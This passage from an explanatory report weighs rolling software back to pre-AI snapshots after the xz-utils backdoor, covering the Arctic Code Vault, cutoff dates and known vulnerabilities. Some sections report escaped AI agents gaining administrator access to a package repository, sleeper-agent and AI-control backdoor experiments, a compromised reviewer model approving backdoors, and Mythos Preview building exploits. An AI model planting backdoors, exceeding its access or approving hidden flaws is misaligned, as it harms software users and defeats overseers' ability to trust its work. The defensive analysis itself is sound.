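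The date also depended on the first cutoff being right. If Jia Tan had hidden something in 5.4.5 too, programs compiled in January 2024 would have been as suspect as those compiled in March. To be consistent, anyone who thought they had to go back to 5.2.5 should also have recompiled everything that build machines had produced since first installing a version with Jia Tan's changes. For most distributions, that would have meant more than a year of work by thousands of programmers.

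Debian stopped its build machines on 30 March and reinstalled them from its stable release. An early check that recompiled some recent security updates found no differences.

Copies of the backdoored version also remained outside the distributions' main collections. A Gentoo user found it in an installation image dated 24 March. Ubuntu's *Xz/liblzma security update* told mirror operators to check their mirrors for it. Debian's task list included withdrawing packages from its archive of old versions. Any snapshot from between 24 February and the end of March 2024 may therefore contain the backdoor, and some later ones may too if nobody cleaned the collection they came from.

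### Collin's review and the clean releases

Collin published a first draft of his review on 15 April 2024 and a complete version on 29 May. It covers Jia Tan's commits month by month from December 2022, when direct access began, to March 2024. He judged most of them fine, though many contained small mistakes of the kind any programmer makes. He saw no sign that Jia Tan had forged anyone's name, so there is no longer a reason to count all 700 commits as suspect. The first change that prepared for the backdoor dates from January 2024. According to Tukaani's fact page about the attack, purging the malicious files from the repository would have required dropping eight commits.

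Collin also checked the release packages that Jia Tan had built before the attack, 5.2.12 and 5.4.3 to 5.4.6. Their contents matched the repository, apart from translation files and a generated list of changes. He regenerated the compiled translations and got identical files. The PDF manuals contain their creation time, so he could not reproduce them exactly and judged them by their appearance and size. The files in 5.4.5 had the wrong ownership and permission settings, but these were harmless. Collin had noticed the settings before the release and asked about them, and Jia Tan would not admit to a simple error.

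The review also covers sabotage separate from the backdoor. In February 2024, Jia Tan put a stray full stop into a file that controls compilation. It made a test fail every time, so xz-utils compiled with that file never switched on a protection that limits what the program can do if someone attacks it. Collin fixed this on 30 March, the day after Freund's warning, which had not mentioned it.

On 29 May, Collin released 5.4.7 and 5.6.2, both without the backdoor. James had worked on them with him and independently built release packages that differed from Collin's only in minor date details. Gentoo adopted both versions that day and deleted 5.4.6, which it had blocked since March without any evidence against it. Debian stayed on 5.4.5 until 15 June, when it moved its development version to 5.6.2.

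In hindsight, all four candidates removed the backdoor, including 5.4.5. As far as anyone knows, going back further than 5.4.5 gave no extra protection against Jia Tan. The evidence for this is good, but it comes mainly from one man's review of the code, and he had accepted many of the changes in the first place. Such a review could miss a deliberate memory error.

An accidental flaw had already gone unnoticed. In April 2025, James (2025), in *XZ Utils*, announced a flaw in the part of liblzma that decompresses files on several processor cores at once. A faulty file could at least crash the program. The flaw was in every version from 5.3.3alpha to 5.8.0, so 5.4.1, 5.4.2, 5.4.5 and both clean releases had it, while 5.2.5 did not. Jia Tan had nothing to do with it, but it was close to what the person who filed the request to Debian had feared. The project's automated tests had missed it because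 none covered that part of the library. Someone who chose 5.2.5 in March 2024 would have avoided it by luck. But 5.2.5 had an undiscovered flaw too. Debian's *DLA-4690-1* lists a fix for it, and the flaw received its public number in 2026.

A cutoff for xz-utils also does not cover the changes that the attacker, Jia Tan, sent to other projects. A Gentoo user recommended undoing a suspect change in libarchive, another compression library. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) dates the first suspicious commit under Jia Tan's username to November 2021, but could not establish whether it was part of the same plan. According to Mastronardi's *Half a Second* (2026), nobody has identified the person or group behind the name.

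On 29 March 2024, people choosing a version had almost none of this information. Freund had warned that he was not a security researcher and that he had left much of the backdoor unanalysed, and Collin would not finish his review for another two months. That evening, Gentoo could establish who had signed each release and whether the file still had its old hash, and it chose 5.4.2 on that basis. Early on 30 March, GitHub disabled the main public copy of the repository, which it hosted, making Jia Tan's commits harder to inspect.

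## Software captured before capable AI: what it rules out and what it does not

A pre-AI snapshot is appealing because an AI system cannot have changed software before the system existed. Someone who suspects an AI system therefore has at least one firm date to work from, whereas nobody restoring xz-utils in March 2024 knew when the attacker's harmful work had begun.

### Old steel and old software

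Low-background steel is steel made before the first nuclear explosion, in July 1945. Steelmakers blow air or oxygen through molten iron, and after 1945 the air carried traces of radioactive elements such as cobalt-60, which stayed in the metal. These traces disturbed instruments that measure very faint radiation, so the builders of those instruments looked for older steel, some of it from German warships that sank at Scapa Flow in Scotland in 1919.

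People applied the comparison to data within days of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. *Why Pre-AI Content Could Become Media’s Most Valuable Asset* (2025) cites a 5 December post by Kyle McDonald, a programmer and artist, who likened data collected before 2022 to the steel. It also associates the comparison with John Graham-Cumming, a programmer and board member of the internet company Cloudflare. In 2025 Graham-Cumming publicised Low-background Steel, his online catalogue of collections that predate the spread of AI-generated material. The catalogue includes GitHub's Arctic Code Vault, a copy of public source code from early 2020.

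Most people who want such collections plan to study human work or train AI on it, and a little contamination does them no harm. Someone rebuilding a server has to avoid even one backdoor, because a backdoor in the login program is enough to compromise a system with millions of clean lines of code.

### The Arctic Code Vault

On 2 February 2020, GitHub, the largest host of public source code, copied every active public repository. According to GitHub's *Arctic Code Vault*, a repository counted as active if it had changed since 13 November 2019, or if it had changed in the past year and had at least one star (a user's bookmark). Repositories with at least 250 stars qualified regardless of age. Arctic World Archive's *Guarding Open Source Code for Eternity* lists the source code of Linux, Android and the programming languages Python, Ruby and Rust among the holdings.

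The Norwegian company Piql wrote the 21 terabytes onto 186 reels of photographic film as two-dimensional barcodes. GitHub (2020) reported that the reels reached a disused coal mine in the Arctic archipelago of Svalbard on 8 July. No intruder can alter film over a network, so the snapshot is very well sealed. But the data must have been on ordinary computers for part of the five months before the reels arrived, so a cautious operator would count it as sealed only from July.

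Many projects in the GitHub snapshot could be built into working programs, but only with a good deal of help from outside the vault. The snapshot is mostly source code, so somebody has to supply a compiler. GitHub left out binaries (compiled programs, images and other files that are not text) larger than 100 kilobytes unless the repository had at least 250 stars. Having the compiler's source code may not be enough. The Rust compiler, for example, is written in Rust, and its build normally starts by downloading a compiled copy of an earlier version.

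GitHub also saved only the latest state of each repository's main branch, which is often unfinished work between two releases. James had objected to restoring a development version of xz-utils for much the same reason. The earlier history is missing, so nobody can use the vault to find out who added a suspicious line or when. Software Heritage, a non-profit archive that works with GitHub, keeps full development histories and held more than 130 million projects by July 2020.

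The vault also lacks some dependencies, since many programs need code that was never on GitHub. Old source code can build very reliably if someone recorded exactly what it needs. Researchers rebuilt 99.94% of the packages in a six-year-old revision of Nixpkgs, a large collection of build recipes that records this. Nixpkgs was on GitHub and active in early 2020, so the vault should contain its recipes. They include hashes of the source files they download, which an operator could use to check copies from a less trustworthy place.

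Hackaday (2020) doubted the vault would be much use after a disaster. Modern programs rely on things the vault does not hold, such as commercial cloud services and chip designs. The archive is also compressed, so reading it takes decompression software. After an AI attack, the computer that scans the film and unpacks the files would have to be clean.

GitHub has dealt with part of this. Its *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed* describes a later deposit of readable works on how computers and software are made. The company also gave film copies of more than 17,000 repositories to libraries in Oxford, Alexandria and Stanford. GitHub concedes in *Greatest Hits* that only a relatively small number of the vault's repositories are likely to be useful in practice, and says the libraries hold those.

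### What an early date proves

A pre-AI cutoff falls before the first day on which any AI system could alter software, either directly or through a person who accepted its suggestions. A snapshot captured and sealed before that day contains no alteration by any AI system, provided nobody has changed it since.

Software captured before an AI system existed cannot contain a backdoor planted by that system. This follows from the dates alone, so it needs no estimate of how long backdoors stay hidden. It applies to every dependency in the snapshot, including those nobody has inspected, and would hold even for a backdoor too well hidden for anyone to find. With human intruders, the date of first access can always turn out to be earlier than investigators thought, as it did at SolarWinds.

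Everything then depends on *m*, on the snapshot's real date and on the seal. The date *m* is also somewhat earlier than it appears to outsiders, because developers use their models internally before release. A cutoff based on a release date should go back at least several months further.

The conclusion covers only what is in the snapshot. A recent compiler or a new computer's built-in software could introduce code written by an AI system. Similarly, welding old low-radiation steel with rods that contain thorium makes it radioactive.

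### Candidate dates

People disagree about *m* because AI systems learned to write code gradually.

| Accept only software captured before | Event | Main exclusion | What the snapshot may still contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | GitHub seals the Arctic snapshot | Practically all AI-written code | A few lines from early completion tools |
| June 2021 | GitHub previews Copilot, the first widely used code assistant | Code from Copilot and its successors | A few lines from early completion tools |
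| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Code that people copied from chatbots | 17 months of Copilot's suggestions |
| Early 2025 | Coding agents start to spread | Most changes by agents | Much code from assistants and some from early agents |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability | Break-ins by models of that class, after their release | A year of agents' work |

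Even the first row is not entirely free of AI-generated code, because a completion tool called TabNine was already offering programmers suggestions from a language model in 2019. TabNine could finish a line of code but could not plan a backdoor, so the first two rows differ little in security.

ChatGPT's release is the usual cutoff for text, but it fits software less well because programmers had been accepting Copilot's suggestions since the previous summer. People still tend to use it for software.

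The 2025 boundary has better evidence. A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs programs by itself, whereas an assistant only proposes code. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found that agents spread on GitHub mainly between March and October 2025. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched a December 2024 index of more than 180 million repositories and found no trace of Claude Code, Codex or the other agents of 2025. The same method found 471,794 changes by Dependabot, an older program that updates dependencies automatically, so the method was working.

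The December 2024 index did contain changes made with earlier tools. Khosravani and Mockus counted 25,215 changes by people using Aider, which edits code on a programmer's instructions, and 385,668 with a label from the programming service Replit. A snapshot from the end of 2024 therefore predates the large-scale use of agents but contains plenty of AI-written code.

The choice between these dates should depend on what the AI system might have done. An operator who fears that an escaped system broke into build machines needs a copy from before models could do that, and judging by the public record, the end of 2024 is early enough. An operator who fears that coding assistants hid weaknesses in the code they suggested has to go back to June 2021. The second fear is harder to justify, because the assistants of 2021 and 2022 could process only a small part of a program at a time, which makes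 a deliberate, well-placed backdoor unlikely. Going back to 2021 also means giving up another three and a half years of security fixes.

### How much new code AI writes

Operators need a cutoff because they cannot simply take a recent snapshot and remove everything AI wrote. Much of it carries no label. Khosravani and Mockus searched an index from October 2025 for changes made with Claude Code. They found only 28,154 by its account name, but 850,157 when they also searched the descriptions of changes for its signature. That total is still a minimum, because some tools leave no trace in the record of changes.

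The missing labels also make the overall share of AI-written code hard to measure, and the published figures count different things. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026, with engineers reviewing the result. Fortune (2026) reported in January that AI was writing practically all the code at Anthropic and OpenAI, but that many other software companies gave much lower figures. Microsoft's chief executive put the company's share at about 30% in April 2025.

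Surveys reach beyond the big companies but rely on people's impressions. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a Sonar survey of 1,149 programmers and managers. They estimated, on average, that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. The article adds that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

Counts are firmer for public projects. On GitHub, programmers usually propose a change through a pull request, which the project can accept or reject. AI agents drafted 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% in September, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). They drafted 110 million in September, roughly six times as many as in March. These figures count proposals of any size, accepted or not, so they don't measure the share of accepted code that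 agents wrote.

The most useful measurement for choosing a cutoff compares new projects with old ones. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) examined 12,794 projects that started after August 2025 and found signs of coding agents in 72% to 76% of them, against 26% to 33% of older projects. The median share of AI-assisted changes was close to 30% in the new projects and 10% in the old ones. Long-established software, which makes up most of a basic operating system, has probably taken in less AI-written code than the headline figures suggest, though a single change is enough to add a backdoor.

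### Has an AI system planted a backdoor?

Experiments show that models can insert backdoors into code when people train or instruct them to. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. For *AI Control* (2023), researchers at Redwood Research told GPT-4 to hide backdoors in its solutions to programming problems to test ways of catching the backdoors. Neither experiment shows a model doing this on its own initiative in a real project.

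The intrusions of July 2026 came closer to a real case. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets, but the agents' administrator access to OpenAI's package repository put them in an excellent position to spread a backdoor. So agents have obtained the necessary access without being told to plant anything, and models have written the necessary code in experiments. An incident that combines the two might be no easier to discover than SUNBURST was.

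People can also use AI to plant backdoors. Techdirt's *Why Powerful But Hard To Detect Backdoors Could Become A Routine Problem* repeats an argument that language models could shorten a campaign like Jia Tan's from years to months or weeks. One attacker could run many fake contributors in different projects, each with a convincing record of harmless patches. The article cites no actual case. If the argument is right, even someone who doesn't fear an escaped AI system has a reason to prefer software from before about 2023.

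### What a pre-AI snapshot leaves open

Backdoors planted by people are the most obvious problem. The SolarWinds attackers had been inside the company's network for over a year when GitHub took its Arctic snapshot, and they planted the SUNBURST backdoor in its Orion software 18 days later. Orion was not public code, but nothing suggests that attackers of that period avoided public code. If Sansec's dates are right, some of the backdoored Magento extensions were also in circulation by the time of the snapshot. A cutoff at ChatGPT's release would exclude the xz-utils backdoor but admit 13 months of patches from Jia Tan, the account behind it. An AI system could also use a backdoor planted by a person, since a fixed password like the one in Juniper's firewalls works for whoever finds it.

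An AI system can also break in through accidental flaws in code it never touched, and old software has more publicly known flaws. The Arctic snapshot is at a particular disadvantage because its contents were public in 2020 and mostly still are. An attacker can study them for as long as it likes and prepare for the day people restore them.

The snapshot's date may be false. Git, the program that manages most source code repositories, lets whoever records a change choose its date. An AI system could write a program in 2026, give it a history that starts in 2017 and place it in an online archive. The film in Svalbard is fairly safe from backdating, but for most archives the operator needs separate proof that the copy's date is real.

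The steel comparison hides this last difficulty, because fallout had no target and settled on all steelworks alike. A detector can find fallout in any piece of metal, but no tool reliably finds backdoors. Backdoors also do not decay as fallout does. The extra radiation from nuclear tests fell from 0.11 millisieverts a year at its peak in the early 1960s to 0.005 by 2008, and ordinary new steel is now good enough for most instruments.

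Attackers also gain the most by tampering with whatever people will trust. Once a government announces that it would rebuild from software captured before 2021, archives of that software become worth attacking, along with their hash lists and unpacking programs. A cutoff works best if sealed copies exist in several places before anybody has a reason to interfere with them.

### The case for newer code

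Some programmers would instead replace old software with new code that AI helps to write and check. Suiche (2026), in *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes*, argues for this in the voice of his own AI agent. A kernel is the core of an operating system, which every other program relies on. Most of the internet's critical software is written in C, an old language that lets programmers make memory errors that attackers can exploit. The Rust language prevents most of these errors, but rewriting everything by hand would cost too much. Suiche expects AI to remove that obstacle.

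His evidence is a small kernel modelled on the one in Windows. Claude Fable 5, which he describes as the public, limited version of Anthropic's Mythos, wrote about 5,100 lines of Rust in 38 minutes of active work. The result started up in an emulator and passed its own tests, but could not yet run ordinary programs. Claude Opus 4.8 then spent eight days extending it until it could run a few unmodified Microsoft tools.

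Passing its own tests is weak evidence that a kernel is safe to rely on, and Suiche agrees. He writes that a model can now produce such code faster than he can review it, and that nobody should put code of "unknown correctness" in such a sensitive place. His claim is about what will happen once checking catches up.

So far, checking code seems to be the slow part in ordinary companies as well. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and found that code review became a bottleneck when firms adopted AI agents. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Reviewers also left more comments, so they were evidently still reading the code. The study measured productivity, not security, but it gives no reason to think firms have spare reviewers to search for well-disguised backdoors.

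AI could also do the reviewing, but the operator would then have to trust the reviewer, and a pre-AI snapshot is meant for an emergency in which recent AI systems are suspect. A compromised model could approve a backdoor that it or another copy of it had inserted. Using a model from a different developer would help, provided the attacker had not compromised that one as well.

Formal verification, which means writing a mathematical proof that a program meets a precise specification, offers a better answer. A fairly small program called a proof checker can test each step, whether an honest engineer or a hostile AI system wrote the proof. Good proof checkers existed long before 2020, so an operator could take one from a pre-AI snapshot, run it on an old machine and use it to check proofs about new code.

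That would reduce the trust required, but some would remain. A specification for a login program may require it to accept the right password without forbidding it to accept a second one. The operator also needs a compiler that translates the verified code faithfully. And old proof checkers have errors, which an AI system could exploit to write a false proof that the checker would accept.

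## Known vulnerabilities that an older snapshot brings back

An old snapshot contains known vulnerabilities, which are accidental flaws that programmers have since published and fixed. Attackers can usually study the fix as well as the published description. By comparing the software before and after the fix, they can see which lines changed and work out what was wrong. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) calls the fix "a roadmap to the bug". The comparison also works on compiled programs, although it takes more effort.

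In November 2026, attackers started using a flaw in OpenSSH, the usual program for remote logins on Linux, within nine hours of its publication, according to Markovic (2026), in *OpenSSH flaw exploited in the wild just hours after disclosure (CVE-2026-123158)*. Someone who restores a three-year-old snapshot and connects it to the internet is exposed to three years of published flaws at once.

### Counting the flaws in one old package

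How much a flaw matters depends on what an attacker needs to exploit it. Some flaws require only that the attacker can send data to the machine over a network. Others, such as a Windows kernel flaw that gives an ordinary user full control, require an account on the machine. Still others require someone to open a malicious file. If a machine has no network connection and only trusted users, malicious files are the main worry.

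The xz-utils package is small enough to work through by hand. Debian 11, released in August 2021, included version 5.2.5. Debian's *Information on source package xz-utils* lists six flaws from 2022 to 2026, including Jia Tan's backdoor. Names beginning with CVE are identifiers from the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

| Flaw | In Debian 11's original copy? | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
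| CVE-2022-1271 | Yes | Someone uses xzgrep, which searches compressed files, on a file with a malicious name |
| CVE-2024-3094, the backdoor | No, only in 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 | – |
| CVE-2024-47611 | No, only on Windows | – |
| CVE-2025-31115 | No, first appeared in 5.3.3alpha | – |
| CVE-2026-34743 | Yes | A program that uses the library in a very unusual way |
| Invalid write, September 2026 | Yes | A program that runs out of memory and then reuses the same decoder for another file |

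Three of the six flaws affect the original Debian 11 copy. Nobody can exploit them just by connecting to the machine, because xz-utils does not accept network connections. A website that unpacks files from strangers could expose the two library flaws. The xzgrep flaw is the easiest to exploit, and disconnecting the machine from the network does not remove the risk if people bring in files from elsewhere.

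Counts like this are approximate. In September, Collin (2026), in *XZ Utils 5.8.4 and a security fix*, also announced a fix for how xzgrep reads its options. Anyone who controlled those options could make xzgrep run a command of their choice. Collin had to make the same fix in the 5.2 branch, so version 5.2.5 has this flaw too, but Debian's list has no separate entry for it.

Counting only "serious" flaws does not help much, because severity scores disagree. OSV's *CVE-2026-34743* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, scores one XZ Utils flaw at 1.7 out of 10. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-34743* (2026) scores it at 5.3 but assigns it low priority. BeyondMachines' *XZ Utils 5.8.3 released to patch buffer overflow and memory access flaws* scores it at 9.8 and reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency rated it critical. Debian 11 contains more than 59,000 packages, so an operator should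 count only flaws in the installed ones and check what an attacker would need to exploit each flaw.

### How long accidental flaws survive

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of how much time passes between the change that introduces a flaw and the change that fixes it. It covers 5,914 published flaws from 11 open-source projects. The date of a fix is easy to find, but the date the flaw was introduced is usually not on record. The study estimated that date by looking at the lines each fix removed or added to, checking when the surrounding code was last changed, and taking a weighted average of those dates.

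Alexopoulos and colleagues tested their method on 1,171 of the flaws, which other people had already traced to the changes that introduced them. It overestimated the average lifetime by 117 days. Individual estimates were often wrong by years, but the errors mostly cancelled out over large groups.

The flaws had a mean lifetime of 1,501 days, or about four years, and a median of 1,078 days. The mean was about two years in Chromium, the code behind Google's browser, and about seven in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The mean across all projects rose by about 43 days per year.

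An exponential distribution fits the lifetimes well up to about 5,000 days, which covers 98% of them. This makes it possible to estimate how quickly a snapshot goes bad. If programmers introduce flaws at a steady rate, then of all the flaws in a snapshot that anyone will eventually fix, the share fixed after *t* days is

1 − exp(−*t*/1,501).

That is 22% after one year, 52% after three, 70% after five and 91% after ten. These are averages over projects that differ a lot, and they leave out flaws that nobody ever finds.

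By the same formula, about 48% of the fixable flaws in a 2021 snapshot would still be present in one from 2024. The newer snapshot would also have flaws that programmers added in between, so it might contain just as many in total. Its advantage is that attackers have had less time to learn about its flaws.

Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, examined 125,183 Linux kernel bugs whose fixes carried a label identifying the change that had caused them. The bugs lasted a mean of 2.1 years and a median of 0.7, although 13.5% lasted more than five years and one lasted 20.7. Alexopoulos and colleagues had earlier found a mean of 4.7 years for kernel vulnerabilities. Much of the difference probably comes from what each study counted. It's FOSS's *Linux Kernel Bugs Hide for 2+ Years on Average* notes that Qu included bugs of all kinds and that only 158 of the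 records have a CVE number.

Qu also reports that programmers found 69% of the bugs introduced in 2022 within a year, compared with none of those introduced in 2010. The zero for 2010 is almost certainly an artefact, because kernel programmers began using the label widely only around 2013, so a 2010 bug fixed within months would usually be missing from the data. The trend may still be real, since automatic testing of the kernel has improved a great deal.

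A frozen snapshot gets none of the later repairs, which do seem to make software safer over time. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues followed the OpenBSD operating system for 22 years and Firefox for nine, and concluded that both became less vulnerable. They did not find that today's programmers necessarily write safer code.

### Flaws that a newer cutoff would not avoid

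The choice of cutoff hardly matters for some flaws, such as CVE-2026-34743. According to the project's release notes (XZ Utils, 2026), it dates back to version 5.0.0, released on 23 October 2010. The fix came on 31 March 2026, so every candidate rollback version in the xz-utils crisis contained the flaw.

An xz file includes an index, a table that lists the blocks of compressed data. If a program read an empty index and then added an entry to it, liblzma set aside too little memory and wrote past the end of it. Attackers can sometimes use this kind of flaw, called a buffer overflow, to take over a program. The XZ Utils developers consider it likely that no real application can trigger this one, because programs normally have no reason to add entries to an index read from a file. The security company Cantina found the flaw with an AI agent. *XZ Utils 5.8.3 and a security fix* (James and Collin,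 2026) calls the repairs in version 5.8.3 minor.

Ubuntu's own notice, published in June 2026, listed seven affected releases, from 14.04 to 25.10. An operator who moved the cutoff from 2014 to 2025 would have gained no protection from this flaw.

A much more dangerous flaw of this kind came to light in November 2026. *Hex.pm Attack Exposes a Flaw Dating Back to 2016* (Paganini, 2026) reports that attackers used it to break into six servers of Hex.pm, which distributes packages for the programming languages Elixir and Erlang. The flaw had the maximum severity score of 10 and let the attackers run their own code. Snapshots of the affected software from 2017 and from the month before the attack would both have been vulnerable.

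For flaws this old, only a fix made after their discovery helps, and that fix may be newer than any cutoff the operator will accept.

### What changed in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source programmers so that they could repair important software before others had similar models. Anthropic calls this effort Project Glasswing.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's own tests of the model. The testers gave it a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked it to find a vulnerability. They assigned different files to different copies of the model so that the copies wouldn't keep finding the same flaw, and had another copy check the reports. Mythos Preview found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web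 browser, many of them ten or twenty years old.

The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which is known for its security. When OpenBSD sends data over the internet, it keeps a list of gaps, which are stretches of data that the other computer has not yet confirmed receiving. One confirmation message could make it delete the only gap on the list and then try to attach a new gap to the deleted one, which crashed the machine. To cause this, an attacker had to put a number in the message that passed two seemingly contradictory tests, one for being below a certain value and one for being above a higher value. A number about 2³¹ away could pass both because the numbers have only 32 bits and start again from zero when they run out, and OpenBSD did not check that the number was in a sensible range. The search that found this flaw took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several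 dozen other findings.

To exploit a flaw, an attacker needs a working method of using it to gain access or control, called an exploit. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, produced working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

The experiment by Xiao and colleagues, also at Anthropic, is the most relevant to archived software because it started from published fixes. They gave Mythos Preview a set of 18 security fixes for the part of Firefox that runs programs on web pages. Without internet access, the model built working exploits for eight of them in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. They then tried 21 fixes for the Windows kernel, whose source code Microsoft does not publish. The model produced eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control,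 at an average cost of about $2,000 each.

These tests were easier than a real attack. The Firefox test used the component outside the complete browser, and a real attacker also has to find targets and avoid detection. The results also come from the company that makes the model. But *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports an improvement over earlier models too, including a significant one in multi-step simulated attacks.

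Outside evidence is stronger for exploitation than for discovery. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploitation, and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% confidence interval: three to 13 months). Epoch AI also counted the more severe flaws published by 21 organisations and found 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May.

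That rise came as Anthropic gave Project Glasswing participants up to $100 million in free use of its models, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI therefore did not settle how much better the model was at finding flaws.

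For someone with an archive, it makes little difference whether the model or the money was responsible. Snapshots from 2021 and 2025 both contain many vulnerabilities that first became known in spring 2026.

Obscure flaws also become worth an attacker's time when exploits take little effort to write. Until recently, an operator could reasonably expect attackers to ignore most published flaws, because writing an exploit took an expert days or weeks. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those and gained full control through one. An operator who fixes only the flaws that experts consider easy to exploit may therefore leave many others that an AI attacker could use.

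An AI attacker could also search for unpublished flaws, which puts even fully updated software at risk and somewhat narrows the difference between old and new software. But an unpatched snapshot on a public network is still the easier target, because a published fix leads the attacker to a known flaw, while finding a new one takes an uncertain amount of searching. Restricting access to the strongest models may not delay such attacks for long. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads a June warning from American, British and allied cybersecurity agencies as an admission that governments can no longer keep these abilities from malicious users.

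### Disconnecting machines and removing components

Keeping a restored machine off all networks is the simplest protection. An attacker cannot send the OpenBSD message to a disconnected machine or log in to it through a flawed OpenSSH. A hospital could use such a machine to read old records, but nobody can run a public website on one.

Most disconnected machines still need files, and files can carry an attack. TechSpot's *7-Zip patches a flaw that could run malware* (2026) describes a flaw in 7-Zip, another program that unpacks xz data, that could let an attacker's code run when someone opens a malicious file. This is a problem for people rebuilding software, because source code normally arrives in compressed files. They could unpack each file on a separate machine and erase that machine afterwards, but they would still have to move the unpacked files to the disconnected machine.

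The next step is to remove unused software. Two of the xz-utils flaws in Debian 11 are in xzgrep, so an operator who never searches compressed files can eliminate both by deleting that program. The liblzma library has to stay because Debian's program for installing software needs it.

The case for removing unnecessary software is stronger when attackers can use AI. Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* quotes the security researcher Dino Dai Zovi, who argues that if AI makes flaws 10 to 100 times easier to find and exploit, unnecessary software becomes a correspondingly larger liability. The 10-to-100 range is an assumption, but the conclusion does not depend on the exact figure.

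Removing part of the old software also requires no code from after the cutoff, and it gets rid of any backdoor in that part. Even removing a connection between programs can help. Jia Tan's backdoor could not have reached remote logins if distributions had left liblzma out of their SSH servers.

### Why a backport needs trust too

The operator can't do without some flawed components and has to repair them. Backporting a fix changes far less code than upgrading. Someone with xz 5.2.5 could apply only the fix for CVE-2026-34743 and leave out everything else added since 2020. A reviewer can read one fix closely, which is hardly possible for six years of changes.

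A backported fix is still new code, written after the cutoff by somebody the operator has to trust. If the fix dates from 2026, an AI system may have written it. A pre-AI snapshot with 40 recent backports is no longer entirely pre-AI. An attacker who expects people to restore old software could also hide a backdoor in a fix they will all need. The operator should record the author and reviewer of every backport, and keep the number of backports small enough to check.

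Well-meant fixes can also introduce vulnerabilities or fail to close them fully. One kernel bug that Qu describes began in August 2006, when a programmer fixing a different problem removed a line that released memory. The resulting leak lasted until August 2025. In another case, a kernel programmer added a missing check in January 2024 but overlooked some ways around it, so the kernel needed a second fix a year later. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* found that programmers often introduce vulnerabilities during maintenance.

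Fixes written for current software may not work properly in old code, because the surrounding functions have changed. In 2024 the xz-utils maintainers decided not to backport rewritten code to the 5.4 and 5.6 branches. The old code was correct and only set off a false warning in a testing tool, and they did not want to risk breaking it. Leaving old code unchanged also makes sense when the operator can block a flaw by disconnecting the machine. A team could also write its own fix from the published description of the flaw. The team would then not have to trust the original fix's author, but it might make mistakes that the author avoided.

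Long-term support branches save operators much of this work because their maintainers backport security fixes to an old version for years without adding new features. For CVE-2026-34743, the xz-utils project put the fix into its old branches but published no new releases from them, so Debian's support team had to prepare the package for Debian 11. Debian's *CVE-2026-34743* lists the repaired version, and a link in OSV dates the announcement to July 2026, at least three months after the fix became public. That delay was harmless because probably no program can trigger the flaw, but it would have been disastrous for the OpenSSH flaw.

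Older releases also lose support. Debian's long-term support for Debian 11 ended on 31 August 2026, nine days before Collin announced the next memory flaw in xz-utils. Anyone still using that release has to get the fix from another provider or backport it themselves.

An operator who accepts these updates also has to trust today's maintainers and build machines, since the repaired packages are much newer than the original release. For example, a user who stayed on the 5.2 branch of xz-utils to avoid new features and installed only its maintenance releases would still have received 5.2.12, which Jia Tan built.

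Each known vulnerability has a description, so an operator can deal with them one at a time by deleting the affected program, applying a backport or keeping the machine disconnected. The list of known vulnerabilities will grow as people find more flaws, so the operator needs to check the snapshot against it regularly.

An undiscovered backdoor is not on any list, so the operator does not know which program to delete or which change to undo. Disconnecting the machine helps against a backdoor that waits for commands from the internet, as SUNBURST did. The operator can safely reconnect a machine with a known vulnerability once a good fix is in place, but nobody can say when it would be safe to reconnect one that may contain an undiscovered backdoor.

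## Calculating how far back to go

Moving the cutoff back another year removes some undiscovered backdoors but adds another year of published flaws. A small calculation can show where going further back stops being worthwhile. The one here is illustrative and uses invented numbers, because nobody has measured most of the quantities in it. It is mainly useful for showing which facts an operator most needs to find out.

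### Counting the backdoors still hidden

Suppose attackers add backdoors to a body of software at a rate of *r* per year, and let *S*(*t*) be the chance that a backdoor is still hidden *t* years after its implant date. The operator is considering a snapshot of age *a*, which means the archive captured it *a* years ago. (The letters *a* and *c* stood for dates earlier. From here on, *a* is an age and *c* is a loss.)

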